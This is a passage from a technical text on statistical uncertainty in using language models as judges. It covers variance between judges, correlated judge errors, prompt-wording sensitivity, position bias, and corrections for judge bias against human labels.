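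Human raters have the same limitation. Anand also analysed SummEval, an older set of article summaries rated by both experts and crowd workers. The ratio of system-by-rater variance to system variance was 0.07 to 0.13 for language model judges, 0.34 for experts and 0.67 for crowd workers. The formula then gives ceilings of about 0.88 to 0.93 for language model judges, 0.75 for experts and 0.60 for crowd workers. Anand warns that this one task may make the language model judges look better than they are, but the results give no reason to think that a single human rater would avoid the problem.

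### Why a reliability figure needs a list of judges

Anand used nine judges, a combination nobody would choose for a real evaluation. Six were current models from two developers, at three levels of capability. The other three were a deliberately weak judge, an old model of the kind that earlier papers used, and a copy of one of the six accessed through a different provider. Anand included these three to study how judges vary, and treats the results for the six current judges as the main ones.

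| Test cases from | Ceiling, nine judges (95% interval) | Ceiling, six current judges (95% interval) | Judges needed for 0.8, nine / six |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.600 (0.44 to 0.71) | 0.798 (0.68 to 0.87) | 25 / 5 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.706 (0.55 to 0.80) | 0.829 (0.71 to 0.90) | 7 / 3 |
| Anand's selected set | 0.746 (0.66 to 0.81) | 0.929 (0.89 to 0.95) | 2 / 1 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.792 (0.69 to 0.86) | 0.918 (0.86 to 0.95) | 2 / 1 |

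The last column assumes 30 test cases and three ratings of each response. By convention, a reliability of 0.8 is good enough for most purposes. No set of test cases reaches it under the nine judges, and all but MT-Bench reach it under the six. (The Arena-Hard figures rest on only 17 test cases.)

The responses and the rubric are the same in both columns. Removing three judges lowered the ratio of system-by-judge variance to system variance from 0.67 to 0.25 on MT-Bench, which changed the conclusion from "unreliable at any size" to "almost acceptable". A reported reliability of 0.8 is therefore hard to interpret without a list of the judges. Even the figures for the six judges cover only two developers' models, and a panel from one developer or from five could give different results.

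Reliability also depends on which systems are compared. It rises with σ_s², so adding one very poor chatbot makes the same judge look more reliable. When Anand kept only ten current frontier models, the system share of the variance in MT-Bench scores fell from 4.5% to 2.8%. Treating each model as one system, rather than counting its three prompt configurations separately, lowered the nine-judge ceiling on MT-Bench from 0.600 to 0.404.

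σ_sj itself, in scale points, is a better figure for an uncertainty budget than the reliability coefficient from such a study. On MT-Bench with the nine judges, it was about 0.17 points on the 0 to 5 scale, or 0.31 on a 1 to 10 scale. It can be entered directly in the interactions row, and it does not grow when someone adds a bad system that all the judges score equally low. A budget for a score checked against a limit also needs the variance in judge severity, which this kind of reliability coefficient leaves out.

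### Disagreement over safety verdicts

General chatbot questions may be a poor guide to safety testing, where most responses are plainly harmless and only a few borderline ones are hard to judge. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) studied verdicts of safe or unsafe on 141 items from AILuminate, a safety benchmark by the industry consortium MLCommons. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 each judged every item eight times under each combination of five prompt wordings and three temperatures, for a total of 50,760 calls.

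About 94% of the verdicts were "safe". Disagreement between judges over particular items accounted for 43.9% of the variance in single verdicts, more than any other source. Messing also broke down the variance of the overall safe rate, the figure that a safety report would print, and found that the sources ranked in a different order.

| Source of variance | Share for one verdict | Share for the overall safe rate |
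|---|---|---|
| Item-by-judge interaction | 43.9% | 16.7% |
| Run-to-run noise and other residual variation | 28% | Under 1% |
| Differences between items in the same hazard category | 18% | 20.8% |
| Judges' general severity | Under 1% | 43.8% |

Averaging explains the reversal, because the item-by-judge variance is divided by 423 (141 items times three judges), while the variance in severity is divided only by three. A difference in severity too small to notice in single verdicts therefore became the largest source of uncertainty in the mean. To check whether one unusual judge was responsible, Messing left out each judge in turn. The judge-related terms together made up 73% of the variance of the safe rate with all three judges, and 68% to 83% with any two.

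The 43.9% does not show how much of the disagreement would remain in a comparison of systems. An item is a test case together with a response, and the analysis has no separate term for the system that wrote the response. Disagreement about a system is therefore mixed with disagreement about test cases, which would cancel in such a comparison, and with disagreement about single responses, which would average out.

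The item-by-judge share also depends on the scale of the analysis. The figures above come from a model that treats each verdict as 0 or 1. A logit model uses the log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of a "safe" verdict. A rise in p from 50% to 55% adds 0.20 to the log odds, but a rise from 94% to 99% adds 1.84. Since nearly all of Messing's items were close to the top of the range, small differences in probability became large differences in log odds, and the item-by-judge share rose to 87%. The interaction is the largest component of a single verdict's variance in both models. A budget for a safe rate needs the variances from the 0-or-1 model, because the budget's rows are in percentage points.

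The three judges may also have disagreed because one of them was less capable. To test this, Messing compared three groups of judges on 24 of the items, with 3,240 calls per group.

| Judges | Item-by-judge share of variance |
|---|---|
| The original three, of mixed capability | 23.8% |
| GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 | 60.6% |
| Three open-weight models | 28.3% |

Messing concludes that capability does not explain the disagreement, since its share was largest among the three frontier models. The check is evidence against a weak judge having caused all the disagreement. But it used only 24 items, and changing the items alone cut the original judges' share from 43.9% to 23.8%. A share can also rise because other components shrink, and the noise share among the frontier judges was half that of the original three. Inferring that better judges generally disagree more would be rash,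 especially as Anand's ceilings rose when only current models remained.

### What a panel of judges can and cannot average out

If the measurand is the mean over acceptable judges, using a panel reduces the uncertainty to the standard deviation of the judges' means divided by the square root of the number of judges. Anand tested this rule by averaging judges in groups of two and three. The system-by-judge variance of the group averages was between 0.93 and 1.11 times the predicted value.

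The standard deviation between judges can be large. In the MT-Bench experiment by Zhu and colleagues, it was between 0.58 and 0.97 points on the 1 to 10 scale, depending on the system, and the choice of judge accounted for more than 94% of the variance in a score from a single judge. They recommend rotating the judges through the test cases so that each scores an equal share, which takes no more calls than using a single judge. With five calls per question, a single judge picked at random ranked a different system first than the full panel did 51% of the time, and rotation cut this to 20%. If the acceptable judges form a short fixed list and the tester uses them all equally, the judge row of the budget is zero.

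Panels help less when the measurand is a rating by people, because judges tend to be wrong about the same items. Suppose n judges each have an error variance of σ² on an item, and any two judges' errors have a correlation of ρ. The error variance of their average is then

(σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the errors of n judges have equal variance and pairwise correlation ρ, their mean score has the same variance as the mean of n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges. This number is called the effective number of judges. When ρ is positive, it cannot exceed 1/ρ, however large the panel.

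Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine judges from seven families. The judges decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli counted a verdict as wrong if it differed from the majority verdict of 100 people. *SynthAVE* (2026) did the same for 21 judge configurations that checked labels for online shopping. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested small open-weight models and recent frontier models on pairs of responses with a known better answer.

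| Panel | Judges | Mean correlation of errors | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven families, sentence pairs | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Shopping labels | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Five small open-weight models, two prompts each | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, general pairs | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| The same three, safety pairs | 3 | 0.60 | 1.4 |

Agreement within such panels is weaker evidence than it would be if the judges' errors were independent. Kohli's nine judges were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items, and they were wrong on 9.1% of those. Independent judges of the same accuracy would have been wrong on about 0.02%. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best single judge.

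Some of the shared error may come from the labels. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, so the "wrong" answer was sometimes a reasonable minority view. The three frontier judges were right on about 92% of the general pairs, and if a few of the reference answers were mistaken, good judges would all be marked wrong on the same items. But even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, Kohli's nine judges were still worth only 2.7 independent ones.

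Models from one family usually share training data and methods, so they may make the same mistakes. In *SynthAVE*, errors had a correlation of 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them. In *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*, Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (2026) report a correlation of 0.82 between two Qwen judges' average scores under different prompting strategies, while a Gemma judge's scores barely correlated with any other judge's. Anand found that the same model accessed through two providers showed at most 5% of the disagreement seen between distinct current models, so such a pair hardly counts as two judges.

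Choosing judges from different developers does not guarantee independence. In Kohli's panel, the correlation was about 0.44 within families and 0.39 across them, and the most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Hossain and colleagues found nearly equal correlations between frontier judges from different providers (0.42) and between three Gemini models (0.40). Adding weaker judges brought in new information, but this is useful only if those judges don't make too many mistakes. Six frontier models were worth 1.9 independent judges, and adding five small open-weight models raised this to 3.8. But the larger panel's majority vote was right on 91.5% of the general pairs, slightly less than the 93.3% that GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 achieved on their own.

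The effective number also does not account for a shared bias that is the same on every item, because a correlation measures only how errors vary from item to item around their average. Suppose people would give a system a mean harm rating of 6.0, and five judges give it 4.6, 4.8, 5.0, 5.2 and 5.4. The panel mean is 5.0, with a standard uncertainty of 0.14 from the choice of judge. Even with the larger coverage factor that five readings require, the interval runs only from 4.6 to 5.4. The judges agree well but are all too lenient, and adding a sixth lenient judge would narrow the interval further around the wrong value.

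In Anand's analysis of the SummEval summaries, consistency improved more than accuracy. Going from one judge and ten articles to nine judges and fifty articles raised reliability from 0.71 to 0.96, but rank correlation with the consensus of three experts rose only from 0.60 to 0.71 and did not improve over the last four designs.

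## Prompt wording, rating scale and order of presentation

Two testers who use the same judge model may word its instructions differently. One may ask whether a statement is factually correct and the other whether it is accurate. Neither has a reason to prefer one wording, so if the choice changes the scores, it adds uncertainty to them.

### Measuring prompt sensitivity

To measure the effect, a tester writes several instructions that ask for the same judgement in different words, then has the judge score the same responses under each. Some wordings may make the judge harsher on everything. Call the variance of this effect σ_V². A wording may also raise the score of one item and lower that of another, which is an item-by-prompt interaction with variance σ_IV². For a mean over N items and V wordings, they contribute

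u² = σ_V²/V + σ_IV²/(N × V)

More items reduce the interaction term but leave σ_V²/V unchanged.

Suppose five wordings give means of 4.0, 4.1, 4.2, 4.3 and 4.4 over the same 200 responses. The variance of these means is 0.025, but part of that comes from interaction and run-to-run noise. If those two have a combined variance of 1.0 per rating, they contribute 1.0/200 = 0.005, which leaves σ_V² = 0.020. The row for prompt wording is then √0.020 = 0.14 points if the tester uses one wording, and 0.06 points if the tester averages over all five. The interaction doesn't get a separate row, because the spread of scores across responses already includes it.

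Skipping the subtraction can cause serious errors. In *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026) had judges compare pairs of responses under many wordings. They split the probability that two verdicts disagree into parts for wording, order of presentation, the interaction of the two, and randomness between calls. As a control, they sent identical prompts labelled as different wordings, so the true wording part was zero. With two calls per prompt, the uncorrected estimate was 0.041 and the corrected estimate was −0.005. On another set of items, the correction changed which of two judges appeared more sensitive to wording.

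They also found that lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 made Qwen3.6 27B more repeatable but more dependent on wording. The part due to randomness between calls fell from 0.354 to 0.006, while the wording part rose from 0.011 to 0.054. This can happen if, for example, one wording gives a 55% chance of choosing response A and another gives 45%. At temperature 1 the two wordings produce similar verdicts on average, but at temperature 0 one always produces A and the other always B. The effect appeared even among prompts that contained the same five sentences in different orders. Testing a judge at temperature 0 with only one wording can therefore make it look more consistent than it is.

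The wordings have to be equivalent. Messing requires all variants to keep the same rubric, inserted material, answer format, amount of reasoning and scoring method. One bad variant can greatly increase the variance attributed to prompts. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test that needs no judge, four prompts gave accuracies between 83.9% and 85.3%, and prompt effects made up 2.7% of the variance of the overall score. A fifth prompt left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many responses broke off before reaching an answer. Counting those responses as wrong would have raised the prompt share to 70%.

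The wordings also have to be varied enough. Arabzadeh and Clarke (2025), in *A Human-AI Comparative Analysis of Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-Based Relevance Judgment*, asked 15 people and 15 language models to write prompts for judging whether a passage is relevant to a search query. They kept 12 writers from each group. The table shows the standard deviation across prompts of the judge's agreement with human labels, calculated from their published variances.

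| Judge and task | Prompts by language models | Prompts by people |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, relevant or not | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| GPT-4o, relevance from 0 to 3 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| GPT-4o, more relevant of two | 0.02 or less | 0.37 |
| Mistral 7B, relevant or not | 0.03 | 0.23 |

Prompts written by people used more varied words than those written by language models and, except on the graded scale, gave much more varied results. Some of the extra variation probably comes from prompts that worked badly, since GPT-4o's average agreement on the yes-or-no task was also lower with people's prompts (0.27 compared with 0.43). But the language models' prompts came from a dozen models. Ten paraphrases from a single model will probably resemble one another even more, so the resulting σ_V is best read as a lower bound.

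### How much wording matters

Published results on wording seem to conflict. In Messing's study of safety verdicts, wording accounted for less than 0.5% of the variance of the overall safe rate. But in *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026), rewording an instruction changed nearly a fifth of a typical judge's ratings on one task.

JudgeSense has 880 items with human labels. Each of 25 judges scored every item twice under each of two wordings. The drop in agreement due to rewording is a judge's agreement with itself on identical prompts minus its agreement across the two wordings.

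| Task | Possible answers | Agreement lost to rewording (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence of a summary | 1 to 5 | 18.1 |
| The same ratings, grouped into 1–3 and 4–5 | Low or high | 7.4 |
| Factual accuracy of a statement | Yes or no | 5.7 |
| Better of two responses | A or B | 4.5 |
| More relevant of two passages | A or B | 3.4 |

Most of the excess on coherence comes from the five-point scale, which has more boundaries for a rating to cross. The judges differed widely, from a loss of 6 points for Gemini 3.7 Flash to 33 for Llama 3 8B. Models from one developer tend to share weaknesses, so Bellibatlu and colleagues grouped the judges by developer before testing whether the average loss exceeded 2 points. They found evidence of a loss that large only for coherence and factual accuracy. The benchmark includes no OpenAI judges, and nobody independently checked that the paired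 instructions call for the same judgement.

The effect of rewording also depends on how the tester runs the judge. When Claude Haiku 4.5 rated the same summaries in batches of fifty through agent software, rewording the prompt lowered its agreement with itself by 12.4 points instead of 20.6. The drop was smaller because the judge's agreement with itself on identical prompts had already fallen from 99.8% to 68.4%, which left less agreement for a new wording to reduce.

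These losses can't go directly into an uncertainty budget, because they don't show which way the ratings moved. Suppose rewording moves 18% of ratings by one point. The mean over 200 items typically shifts by only about 0.03 points if those ratings are equally likely to move up or down, but by 0.18 if they all move the same way. The tester needs the mean under each wording to tell which case is closer to the truth.

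Messing's figure for the average effect of wording is small for a different reason, which is that no wording made all three judges more lenient. But the wordings affected each judge differently, and this prompt-by-judge interaction made up 12.4% of the variance of the safe rate. That is its share after averaging over five wordings and three judges, which divides the interaction variance by 15 but the variance from the judges' general severity (43.8% of the total) only by three. Without the averaging, the ratio of interaction variance to severity variance would be (12.4 × 15)/(43.8 × 3), or about 1.4. For a tester who uses one judge and one wording, as most do, the interaction would therefore be a larger source of uncertainty than the judge's general severity.

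Mehrabi and colleagues found a similar pattern in a study where four open-weight judges scored texts in 27 languages on a scale from 1 to 5, using up to nine prompting strategies. The table shows the shares of variance in more than a million scores.

| Task | Judge | Prompting strategy | Judge-by-strategy interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks together | 8.7% | 1.2% | 5.6% |
| Translation | 0.6% | 0.7% | 1.7% |
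| Summarisation | 43.8% | 5.7% | 16.5% |
| Question answering | 25.1% | 5.9% | 24.7% |
| Maths | 22.2% | 3.6% | 29.7% |

On every task, the interaction between prompting strategy and model is larger than the effect of the strategy alone. For example, translating the instructions into the language of the text raised Gemma 3's average score by 0.83 points and lowered Aya Expanse's by 0.32.

However, these shares are a poor guide to the effect of rewording. The strategies included giving examples, asking for step-by-step reasoning and changing the language of the instructions, which are all much bigger changes than a paraphrase. Most of the texts were human-written reference answers, so they differed little in quality, and the judges' quirks made up a larger share of the variation. Part of the interaction also comes from Gemma 3, which gave correct answers to questions an average of 2.29 out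 of 5 under the plainest prompt but gave scores in line with the other judges' under the other strategies.

The effect of a prompt can reverse between test cases. In AgentJudgeBench, Verma and colleagues compared a free-form prompt with a structured one that asked for a separate score on each of four criteria. With Qwen3-32B judging a Llama model, the structured prompt raised agreement with the rule-based scorer by 4.8 to 6.5 percentage points. With QwQ-32B judging the much smaller SmolLM3, it raised agreement by 3.9 points on easy queries and 2.4 on medium ones, but lowered it by 0.8 on hard ones.

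*Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) argues that prompt sensitivity is largely an artefact of how evaluators score answers, because it mostly disappears when a language model does the scoring. But the paper varied the prompts given to the systems under test, not the judge's instructions. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrased prompts, which probably limited how much they differed.

The conflict mostly disappears when results are compared for the same number of judges and the same type of scale. Averaged over several judges, paraphrasing a yes-or-no question has little effect. The effect can be considerable for one judge, and greater on a graded scale. A harm rating from 1 to 10 by a single judge involves both one judge and a graded scale, so a tester should measure σ_V for that judge and task rather than borrow a share of variance from a published study.

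### A changed rubric or scale

Some changes to a prompt change the quantity the judge is asked to measure. If a tester tells the judge to give at least a 6 to any response with partial instructions, the mean harm rating will probably rise, but that does not make the old mean wrong. The two rubrics define different measurands, so averaging over them would not give an estimate of either one.

Testers can decide whether a wording choice belongs in the uncertainty budget by asking whether they could defend one version over the other. They could not defend "accurate" over "factually correct", so that choice is arbitrary and its effect belongs in the budget. But a rule about partial instructions reflects a view of what counts as harm, so the tester should choose one rule, report it and keep it fixed.

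Verma and colleagues tested two default scores for cases where the judge had no reference answer: 1.0 in their original prompt and 0.5 in an alternative. Changing the default alters the scoring rule as well as the wording. The lower default raised agreement with the rule-based scorer on hard queries by 0.4 points for responses from Llama 3.3 70B and by 5.6 points for those from SmolLM3. The default matters most for systems that make many mistakes, because a high one gives wrong answers the benefit of the doubt. In a safety test, it could determine whether an ambiguous response counts as harmful.

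Changing the rating scale also affects more than the units. Anand converts differences in proportion to the range, so 0.2 points on a scale from 1 to 10 become 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 5. This is reasonable for comparing published results, but it assumes that judges spread their ratings over both scales in the same way. A coarser scale can make ratings steadier, as in JudgeSense, but it discards information. If ratings of 1 to 3 all count as "low", a system that improves from 3 to 1 shows no change.

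A better rubric and scale can help more than extra judges. Anand scored MT-Bench questions with a general-purpose rubric from 0 to 5, then with the benchmark's own template, 1-to-10 scale, and reference answers for maths, reasoning and coding. To make the comparison fair, Anand kept only the 38 systems, 33 questions and eight judges that both versions shared.

| | General rubric | MT-Bench's own version |
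|---|---|---|
| Share of variance due to systems | 4.8% | 8.4% |
| Highest reliability possible with one judge | 0.623 | 0.798 |
| Judges needed for a reliability of 0.8 | 18 | 3 |
| Smallest detectable difference (0 to 5 scale) | 0.61 | 0.56 |

The number of judges falls by a factor of six, but the smallest detectable difference falls by only 8%. Most of the gain in reliability therefore came from scores that spread the systems further apart. That improves a ranking, but a score that must meet a fixed limit depends on the uncertainty in points, which hardly changed.

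Anand changed the template, the scale and the reference answers together, so the experiment can't show which of them helped. The reference answers may also have changed the measurand, since a judge given the correct solution can mark a maths answer on correctness and rely less on how convincing it looks. The benchmark's designers probably wanted this, but it means the two columns may not measure the same quality.

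### Pairwise scoring and position bias

Anand also tried replacing ratings with pairwise comparisons. Four judges compared each of 12 systems with GPT-4o mini on 24 test cases, seeing every pair of responses in both orders. The highest reliability possible with one judge rose to 0.986, with a 95% interval from 0.934 to 1.000. Without the systems from 2023, it was still between 0.954 and 0.974. Judges evidently agree much more on which response is better than on how many points a response deserves.

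Reliability can be high even when small differences are undetectable. The systems' win rates against GPT-4o mini range from 10% to 87%, and systems that far apart are easy to rank. With one judge, two systems' win rates must differ by 19.1 percentage points to be distinguishable on 30 test cases, and by 9.8 points on 805. Anand's variances imply that the required difference would still be about 9.2 points with unlimited test cases. The median improvement in 53 published win-rate comparisons was 7.0 points.

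Pairwise scoring also introduces position bias. A system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its response came first than when it came second. The shift had a standard deviation of 7.3 points across systems and reached 25 points for one system.

A tester who knows the average shift can correct for it. Suppose the judge always saw the system's response first. The unbiased win rate lies midway between the two orders, so the tester could subtract half the average shift, or 4.3 points. But the shift differs between systems, and half of its standard deviation, about 3.7 points, would remain as a standard uncertainty. (This may be somewhat too large, since some of the spread in such a small experiment is noise.)

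Balancing the order works better. The tester shows the judge each pair in both orders and averages the results. If a system wins 60% of comparisons when its response comes first and 50% when it comes second, its balanced win rate is 55%. Each system's own shift cancels, so the tester doesn't need to know how large it is. Running both orders doubles the number of calls. Choosing the order at random for each pair avoids the extra calls and is nearly as good. With 200 pairs, an uneven split between the orders would add a standard uncertainty of only about 0.3 points for a system with the average shift, or 0.9 points for the most affected system. Neither method removes the uncertainty from the choice of test cases and judges. The detectable differences of 19.1 and 9.8 points already assume balanced orders.

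Balancing the order of presentation can't recover a preference that position bias has hidden. If the judge always picks the response shown first, the two orders give opposite verdicts and the pair ends in a tie, even if one response is better. Feng and colleagues took a vote of four verdicts on each pair, using two prompt wordings in both orders. When they lowered Qwen's temperature from 1 to 0, two-to-two ties rose from 19% to 39% of all votes. In 905 of the 929 ties collected at temperature 0, all four verdicts had gone to the response shown first.

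The tester then has to decide how to count the ties. When Feng and colleagues counted a tie as a failure to answer, reducing the temperature lowered Qwen's accuracy by 1.9 percentage points. When they settled each tie by a coin toss, reducing the temperature raised accuracy by 8.0 points. Neither change is clearly different from zero, but the gap between them is. The rule for ties is therefore part of the definition of the measurand, and the tester should choose it before seeing the results.

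## Systematic error measured against human labels

More runs, items, judges and wordings all reduce uncertainty in the same way, by averaging. But averaging has no effect on an error that every score shares. Write a judge's score for item i on run k as

score = h_i + b + e_ik

where h_i is the rating people would give, b is the judge's bias and e_ik is noise with variance σ². The mean over N items and K runs is the mean human rating, plus b, plus noise with variance σ²/(N × K). More scores shrink only the noise. If people would give a system a mean harm rating of 4.8 and the judge rates everything 0.6 points too low, a million scores will give 4.2 with a tiny standard error.

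Panels of judges have the same problem if their members share a bias. In *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026) took the majority vote of 17 judges on pairs of responses from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two chatbot responses. The majority disagreed with the human vote on 34% of pairs, though some of that is probably human inconsistency. Ba and colleagues also built a risk score, without human labels, from the judges' uncertainty and how changing the prompts affected their judgments. In the half of pairs with the lowest risk, the majority still disagreed with the human vote on 19.5%. A score like this can help a tester choose which items people should check, but it doesn't estimate b.

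Estimating b takes a calibration set, and how to use it depends on whether the judge gives verdicts or ratings.

### Correcting a pass rate

Suppose a judge decides whether each response passes a safety rubric, and people would pass a share θ of the responses. The judge's sensitivity, q₁, is the share it passes of the responses people would pass. Its specificity, q₀, is the share it fails of the responses people would fail.

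The judge's passes have two sources. It correctly passes a share q₁ of the good responses and wrongly passes a share 1 − q₀ of the bad ones, so the expected judged pass rate is

p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀)

With a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, this becomes p = 0.3 + 0.6θ.

| True pass rate θ | Judged pass rate p | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | +0.30 |
| 0.333 | 0.50 | +0.167 |
| 0.50 | 0.60 | +0.10 |
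| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.90 | −0.10 |

The judge overestimates the pass rate of systems whose true pass rate is below 0.75 and underestimates it for those above. At 0.75, wrong passes and wrong fails cancel out. Two systems whose true pass rates differ by 10 percentage points appear only 6 points apart.

Solving the equation for θ gives the correction:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Chungpa Lee and colleagues applied it to language model judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. If a judge passes 90% of the outputs that humans pass and fails 70% of the outputs that humans fail, a judged pass rate of 0.5 is corrected to (0.5 + 0.7 − 1)/(0.7 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.2/0.6 = 0.333.

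The denominator, q₀ + q₁ − 1, is Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the human labels. Dividing by a small J magnifies every error in the inputs.

The tester has to estimate p, q₀ and q₁ from data, and Lee and colleagues combine their uncertainties in this formula:

u² = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ²q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

Here n is the number of responses that only the judge has marked, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of calibration responses that human labelers marked as fails and passes. The formula is the GUM's root-sum-of-squares rule with sensitivity coefficients other than 1. These coefficients are unrelated to the judge's sensitivity. For example, n could be 1,000, with a calibration set of 200 responses split evenly between fails and passes.

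| Source | u of the input | Coefficient | Contribution to u |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged pass rate, 1,000 responses | 0.016 | 1.67 | 0.026 |
| Specificity, 100 responses | 0.046 | 1.11 | 0.051 |
| Sensitivity, 100 responses | 0.030 | 0.56 | 0.017 |
| Combined | | | 0.060 |

The 95% interval for the corrected rate runs from 0.22 to 0.45. The interval for the uncorrected rate would be much narrower, from 0.47 to 0.53, but it wouldn't contain 0.333. In simulations with this judge and these sample sizes, Lee and colleagues found that uncorrected intervals almost never contained the true rate, except where it was close to 0.75. Corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time. For small calibration sets, they recommend an adjusted interval that adds one correct and one incorrect verdict to each calibration count. In this example, the adjusted interval runs from 0.21 to 0.44.

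Most of the uncertainty comes from the calibration set. If the judge marked 100,000 responses instead of 1,000, u would fall only from 0.060 to 0.054.

### Numeric scores and prediction-powered inference

A numeric score has a simpler correction. The tester subtracts the judge's score from the human score on each calibration item, averages the differences and adds the result to the judge's mean over the test items. If the two sets don't overlap, the uncertainty is

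u² = s_J²/n + s_D²/m

where s_J is the standard deviation of the judge's scores on n test items and s_D is the standard deviation of the human-minus-judge differences on m calibration items.

Suppose the judge's mean harm rating over 1,000 items is 4.2, with a standard deviation of 2.3. On 100 other items from the same system, human ratings average 0.6 points higher than the judge's, and the differences have a standard deviation of 1.2. The corrected mean is 4.8. The 1,000 items contribute 0.07 points of uncertainty and the correction contributes 0.12, for a combined u of 0.14. If the human ratings also have a standard deviation of 2.3, the 100 human ratings alone would give a u of 0.23, so using the judge reduces the uncertainty by about 40%.

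This calculation is the basic form of prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023 to combine a few true labels with many machine predictions. The predictions give a precise but biased average, and the labels measure the bias. The method helps when the differences between judge scores and human ratings vary less than the human ratings do. With a poor judge the differences can vary more, which makes the corrected average noisier than the average of the human ratings alone.

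A later version, PPI++, prevents this by giving the judge a weight, λ:

estimate = human mean on the calibration set + λ × (judge's mean on the test set − judge's mean on the calibration set)

If the judge scores the test set higher than the calibration set, the calibration set probably contains slightly lower-rated items by chance, so the human mean needs to rise a little. A weight λ scales this adjustment, with 1 giving the simple correction and 0 ignoring the judge. The tester picks the λ that minimises the variance, and a worse judge gets a smaller λ.

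The same method works for pass rates if a pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0. The next table uses the earlier judge, with sensitivity 0.9 and specificity 0.7, and a true pass rate of one third. It assumes that people label 200 randomly chosen responses from the system under test and the judge marks 1,000 others. The random sample of 200 would contain about 133 fails and 67 passes, which suits the Rogan–Gladen correction slightly better than the equal split above.

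| Method | u of the pass rate |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 0.055 |
| Prediction-powered inference, λ = 1 | 0.036 |
| The 200 human labels alone | 0.033 |
| PPI++, λ = 0.44 | 0.029 |

The tester would do better to report the human labels alone than to apply the Rogan–Gladen correction to the judge's verdicts. With PPI++, the judge's 1,000 verdicts help a little, adding about as much information as 70 extra human labels.

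Lee and colleagues worked out when a corrected judge estimates the pass rate with less variance than the labels used to calibrate it, assuming that the judge can mark an unlimited number of responses. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 0.85. When both are 0.90, the corrected judge has the smaller variance only for true pass rates between 0.17 and 0.83. At 0.95, that range widens to between 0.06 and 0.94. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was good enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1 mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, an easier task.

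These ranges are a problem for safety tests, where a well-behaved system may pass 98% of the time. At that pass rate, even when a judge is right 95% of the time, correcting for its errors adds more uncertainty than using the judge removes.

### When the calibration set comes from elsewhere

The Rogan–Gladen correction stays valid when the calibration and test sets have different pass rates, provided that the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same on both, and this may justify its larger variance. Suppose the true pass rate is 0.25 in the calibration set and 0.5 in the test set. The judge in the example passes 45% of the first set and 60% of the second. The average human-minus-judge difference on the calibration set is 0.25 − 0.45 = −0.20, so the simple correction estimates the test pass rate as 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40, which is 10 points too low. The Rogan–Gladen formula gives the true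 rate, (0.60 − 0.30)/0.6 = 0.50.

A correction for the average error in numeric scores depends on the answers used to estimate it. Zhu's judge credited answers with an average of 0.46 too many checklist elements because it accepted 10.4% of absent elements and rejected only 0.1% of those present. At these rates, an answer with two of the ten elements would get about 0.8 too many, and an answer with nine would get about 0.1 too many. Subtracting 0.46 would be roughly right for a similar set of answers, but too much for a system whose answers usually contain eight elements, where the expected excess is about 0.2.

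To extend the Rogan–Gladen approach to a rating scale, the tester records how often the judge gives each rating for each human rating, then inverts the table. Lee and colleagues simulated this with 1,000 papers on a six-point review scale, 200 calibration items and a judge that avoided extreme ratings. People would have given 250 papers a "weak accept". The judge gave that rating to 312 on average, and the correction reduced the average to 265. For "weak reject", where the true number was 300, the correction moved the average from 322 to 280, which was almost as far from the true number. The corrected counts were also two to five times as variable as the uncorrected ones. A scale from 1 to 10 needs a table with 100 entries, and a few hundred labels can't fill it reliably, so the tester would have to merge ratings or assume that the judge's rating rarely differs from the human one by more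 than a point or two.

The correction still works when the pass rate changes, so a tester might calibrate a judge once and reuse the result for every new system. James Fiedler tested this in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered maths and biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. The judges saw each model's reasoning without its final answer and had to decide whether it led to the correct answer. An answer key replaced human labels, so rater disagreement did not affect the results.

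On the biology questions, Gemma was right 76.6% of the time and Qwen 71.8%, a true difference of +0.048 in Gemma's favour.

| Estimate of Gemma minus Qwen | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | −0.127 | −0.115 |
| Rogan–Gladen, Qwen's calibration set used for both | −0.330 (−0.493 to −0.194) | −0.218 (−0.341 to −0.117) |
| Rogan–Gladen, a calibration set for each model | −0.002 (−0.635 to +0.528) | −0.066 (−0.641 to +0.346) |
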